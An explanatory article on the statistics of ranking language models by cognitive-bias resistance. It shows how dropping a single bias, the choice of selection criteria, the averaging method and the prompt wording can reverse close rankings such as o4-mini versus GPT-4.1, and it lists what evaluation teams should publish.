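Studies often combine a model's results into one average, and readers use it to decide which model is less biased. For example, *Ranking LLMs on Cognitive Biases*, a public leaderboard from Knipper and colleagues' Bridge-AI Lab, ranks models by overall bias resistance. When two models have close scores, adding or removing one bias can change which ranks higher.

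### A ranking that one bias can reverse

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 have the highest average bias resistance scores in Knipper and colleagues' results, at 0.822 and 0.821. Both models date from 2025 and serve here only to illustrate the arithmetic. The table gives each model's score on each bias, then what its average would be without that bias.

| Bias | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini's average without it | GPT-4.1's average without it |
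|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| Availability | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.972 | 0.992 | 0.801 | 0.797 |
| Framing | 0.941 | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.823 |
| Interpretation bias | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.828 | 0.818 |
| Loss aversion | 0.806 | 0.752 | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| Overattribution | 0.656 | 0.894 | 0.846 | 0.811 |
| Representativeness | 0.719 | 0.527 | 0.837 | 0.863 |

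o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each lead in four of the eight cases. Without overattribution, o4-mini leads by 0.035. GPT-4.1 also falls behind Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which would average 0.826. Without representativeness, GPT-4.1 leads by 0.027.

A simple rule shows when this can happen. Suppose one model leads by an average of D over m biases, and by d on one particular bias. Without that bias, its lead is

(m × D − d) / (m − 1)

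which is negative if d is larger than m × D. With eight biases and an average lead of 0.01, removing any bias on which the leader is ahead by more than 0.08 reverses the order. With thirty biases, the leader would have to be ahead by more than 0.30 on the removed bias, so a single entry matters less in a longer list.

Removing several biases can change the result more. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight, 35 favour o4-mini and 35 favour GPT-4.1. Testing only availability, framing, loss aversion and representativeness would give o4-mini a lead of 0.10, while testing only the other four would give GPT-4.1 the same lead. Someone who had seen the scores could therefore pick a reasonable-looking list to support either conclusion.

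The choice of biases is less likely to change the order of two models when their averages are far apart. Both models beat Qwen2.5-0.5B on all eight biases, so no selection from those eight could put it ahead. But the models ranked 7th to 13th all have averages between 0.733 and 0.744. Llama-3.3-70B is second among these seven, and would be sixth if overattribution were left out.

### What the selection criteria would do

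A team's choice of biases can change which AI system ranks first, even if the team uses a reasonable criterion and hasn't looked at the scores. The next table shows the results of applying several such criteria to the same data.

| Rule | Biases counted | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect replicated in Many Labs 1 or 2 | Anchoring, framing, overattribution | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| At least three of Knipper and colleagues' four sources name it | Anchoring, availability, confirmation bias, representativeness | 0.85 | 0.82 |
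| The biased answer to the published example is clearly an error | Anchoring, availability, framing | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Proposed common mechanisms count once | All eight, with availability and representativeness averaged into one score, and confirmation bias and overattribution into another | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Every prompt counts equally | All eight, with anchoring and representativeness counting twice as much as the four biases that have the fewest prompts | 0.82 | 0.80 |

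Requiring a large replication favours GPT-4.1, and the other rules favour o4-mini. The last rule keeps every bias on the list and changes only the weights. A programmer could apply this rule unintentionally by averaging all the answers together instead of averaging the answers for each bias first.

Huang and colleagues also found that the ranking of models depended on which family of biases they tested. In the judgement tests, Qwen2.5-72B's answers shifted least, by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B. In the information-processing tests, Qwen did worst of the three. The order of presentation affected 66% of its choices, compared with 30% of GPT-4o-mini's.

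### Averages and random answers

How a study averages its scores can also make a model look better or worse. In Malberg and colleagues' study, the random program looks unbiased by its average signed score, but its average absolute score of 0.54 makes it look more biased than any real model. The real models scored between 0.32 and 0.41.

Random shifts cancel out in the signed average but not in the absolute one. The figure of 0.54 is the average absolute shift after dividing each shift by the larger of the two answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, there are 121 equally likely pairs of random answers. The scores of all the pairs whose larger answer is M add up to M + 1. For M = 2, for example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) score 1 each, (2, 1) and (1, 2) score 0.5 each, and (2, 2) scores 0, for a total of 3. The totals for M from 1 to 10 add up to 65, and 65/121 is about 0.54.

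This baseline depends on the formula, so each study needs its own. If a study divided the difference between two answers by the full length of the scale, as Kraishan does, the same random answers would average 0.36. Each study should also give each model the control version twice and measure how much the answer changes. If a model's answers differ by 0.25 between two identical prompts and by 0.30 between control and treatment, most of the 0.30 is probably noise.

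Signed averages can also make a model look less biased when the list includes reversed biases, because negative scores offset positive ones. GPT-4o's average over Malberg and colleagues' thirty biases is 0.20. That includes −0.43 on status quo bias and −0.84 on the disposition effect, both far from neutral, and without those two its average would be 0.26.

A model can also get a low bias score by failing at the task. The smallest Llama model had a surprisingly low average bias, but it failed to choose an option in 33% of the tests. Evaluations should report the share of unusable answers with every score.

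### More biases or more items?

Writing items takes most of the work, so a longer list usually means fewer items for each bias. If a team divides B items equally among m biases, the standard error for each bias (roughly, how far its average is likely to be from the value that unlimited items would give) is

σ × √(m/B)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores across items. The table assumes 240 items and a σ of 0.3.

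| | 8 biases | 30 biases |
|---|---|---|
| Items for each bias | 30 | 8 |
| Standard error for each bias | 0.055 | 0.106 |
| Significance threshold for each test | 0.00625 | 0.00167 |
| Smallest average score that would be significant | 0.16 | 0.53 |

The thresholds use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false finding across the list at 5% or less. A team that tested thirty biases would therefore have less precise results and need stronger evidence for each bias.

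The anchoring effect that Kraishan measured in recent models, 0.163, would be barely significant in the study of eight biases and far from significant in the study of thirty. Even with eight biases, a model whose true score was exactly at the threshold for significance would produce a significant result only about half the time.

The last row accounts for the added uncertainty when a team estimates σ from the same few items. The usual normal approximation leaves out this uncertainty and would put the limit for thirty biases at 0.33 instead of 0.53. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on simulated results with known true values. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

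The approximation fails completely when every answer is the same. If a model gives no biased answers to eight items, the formula produces an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend instead, runs from 0% to 32%.

A longer list still has an advantage for a study of how biased models are in general. Two models differ more on some biases than on others, and a short list may happen to contain the ones that favour one model. If the biases were a random sample from a larger set, the standard error of the average gap between two models would be

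√(τ²/m + σ²/B)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gap from one bias to another, and σ is now the standard deviation of the gap across items. The observed gaps between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 have a standard deviation of about 0.13. With that value for τ, a σ of 0.3 and 240 items, the standard error is 0.050 for eight biases and 0.031 for thirty.

A longer list of biases compares models better overall but measures each bias less well. But real lists are not random samples, and a list of thirty biases chosen because they are well known may favour one model as much as a list of eight. A team that wants to say which biases a model has would do better to test fewer biases with more items for each.

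### Repeated answers and near-copies

Asking the same question many times looks like a cheap way to gain precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why the gain soon runs out. If a team collects K answers to each of n items, the squared standard error of the average is

(variance between items + variance between answers to one item / K) / n

More answers to each item reduce only the second part. Suppose a team has eight items, and both standard deviations are 0.3. The standard error is 0.150 with one answer to each item, 0.111 with ten and 0.106 with a thousand. Sixteen items with ten answers each would lower it to 0.079, with 160 answers in total instead of 8,000.

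Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem either, because it stops answers from varying between runs but makes the result depend more on which items the team wrote. In an example adapted from Miller, the chance of a biased answer is spread evenly across items from 0% to 100%, so the variance between items is 1/12. At temperature zero, a model always gives its more likely answer, so the chance for each item becomes either 0% or 100% and the variance triples to 1/4.

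Near-copies of an item have a similar effect to repeated answers. Miller calculated standard errors for a reading test with many questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave 0.44 points, and allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34.

Knipper and colleagues made 125 prompts from each template by changing the details and the amount of background. If all 27,500 answers were independent, the standard error of o4-mini's average would be about 0.002. If the 125 prompts from one template always got the same answer, the standard error would be about 0.025. In either case, o4-mini's lead of 0.001 over GPT-4.1 is a statistical tie. In the second case, even the largest gap between the two models, 0.238 on overattribution, would not quite be significant in a simple comparison.

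Comparing the models item by item can give a more precise estimate of the difference between them without more test data, because some items are hard for both models. If each model's score has a standard error of 0.055 and their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.077 to 0.055.

### The wording of the prompt

Even a large set of items can mislead if they all phrase the test the same way. Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, distinguishes the statistical uncertainty that Miller measures from systematic uncertainty, which comes from hidden biases in an experiment's design. Collecting more data with the same design reduces only the statistical uncertainty.

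Pagliaro's 2026 study in the journal *Electronics* tested eleven biases in eight models. For most of the biases, differences between prompt wordings contributed more uncertainty than random variation between answers did. Many sizeable effects were significant in an analysis of individual trials but not in a conservative test that compared wordings.

The same data can show a clear bias or no clear bias, depending on the analysis. Suppose a team words an anchoring test in five ways and finds average shifts of 0.30, 0.05, 0.22, −0.04 and 0.17, for an overall average of 0.14. With 1,000 answers to each wording and a standard deviation of 0.3 between answers, the 95% interval is about 0.13 to 0.15 if the analysis treats all 5,000 answers as independent, but −0.03 to 0.31 if it treats the five wordings as the independent observations. The second interval includes zero, so the model may have no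 general tendency to anchor.

The right analysis depends on the claim. A company that will always use the first wording needs to know its shift of 0.30, which thousands of answers to that wording will measure well. A researcher who says that a model has an anchoring bias is making a claim about wordings nobody has tried, so the wider interval applies.

Changing the wording of a prompt can shift scores by more than the gaps between ranked models. Across Knipper and colleagues' five levels of prompt detail, the average score of all models and biases ranged from 0.610 to 0.655. That difference of 0.045 is four times the gap between the models in 7th and 13th place. For representativeness, the score fell from 0.442 to 0.396 at the second level and rose to 0.502 at the third, so a team that used only the second level would have judged the seriousness of the bias differently from a team that used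 only the third.

Averaging over many wordings can remove an accidental preference from the overall result. Columbia Business School describes research in which combining the answers to multiple randomised prompts reduced a response bias to 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama, where 50% means no bias. But a user who asks only once still gets the preference that comes with that prompt. A study should therefore report how much the scores vary between wordings as well as their average.

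### What a team should publish

Readers can check the effect of the selection only if a team publishes the decisions behind it, as Malberg and colleagues did. Knipper and colleagues did not, but they did publish every model's score on every bias, which makes it possible to recalculate their ranking. A complete record would have five parts:

1. **The candidate list.** This gives every effect the team considered and where the list came from. The team should date it and fix the final selection before running the models, so that nobody can choose biases to suit the results.
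2. **A verdict on each criterion.** For each candidate, the team states the evidence on replication, relevance, overlap with other effects, whether a model could show it, and whether the biased answer is an error. "Unknown" is a useful verdict, because it distinguishes an effect that failed a test from one that nobody has tested.
3. **The rejected effects, with reasons.** For example, the entry for incidental anchoring could cite the failed replication in Many Labs 2 and say that the team tests it separately, as sensitivity to irrelevant details.
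4. **Separate scores for each bias.** Each score needs an interval, the number of independent items and wordings, the share of unusable answers and the score of a random program. An average alone would hide a model like gpt-oss-120B, which followed the group only when the prompt named the conformity experiment and never showed a sunk-cost effect.
5. **Rankings with each bias left out.** For eight biases, this means eight more rankings, and the team can calculate them from scores it already has.

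The last part could be a range of ranks beside each model's usual rank. The ranges would be 1st to 2nd for o4-mini and 1st to 3rd for GPT-4.1, so a buyer would have reason to choose between them based on the biases that matter for the job.
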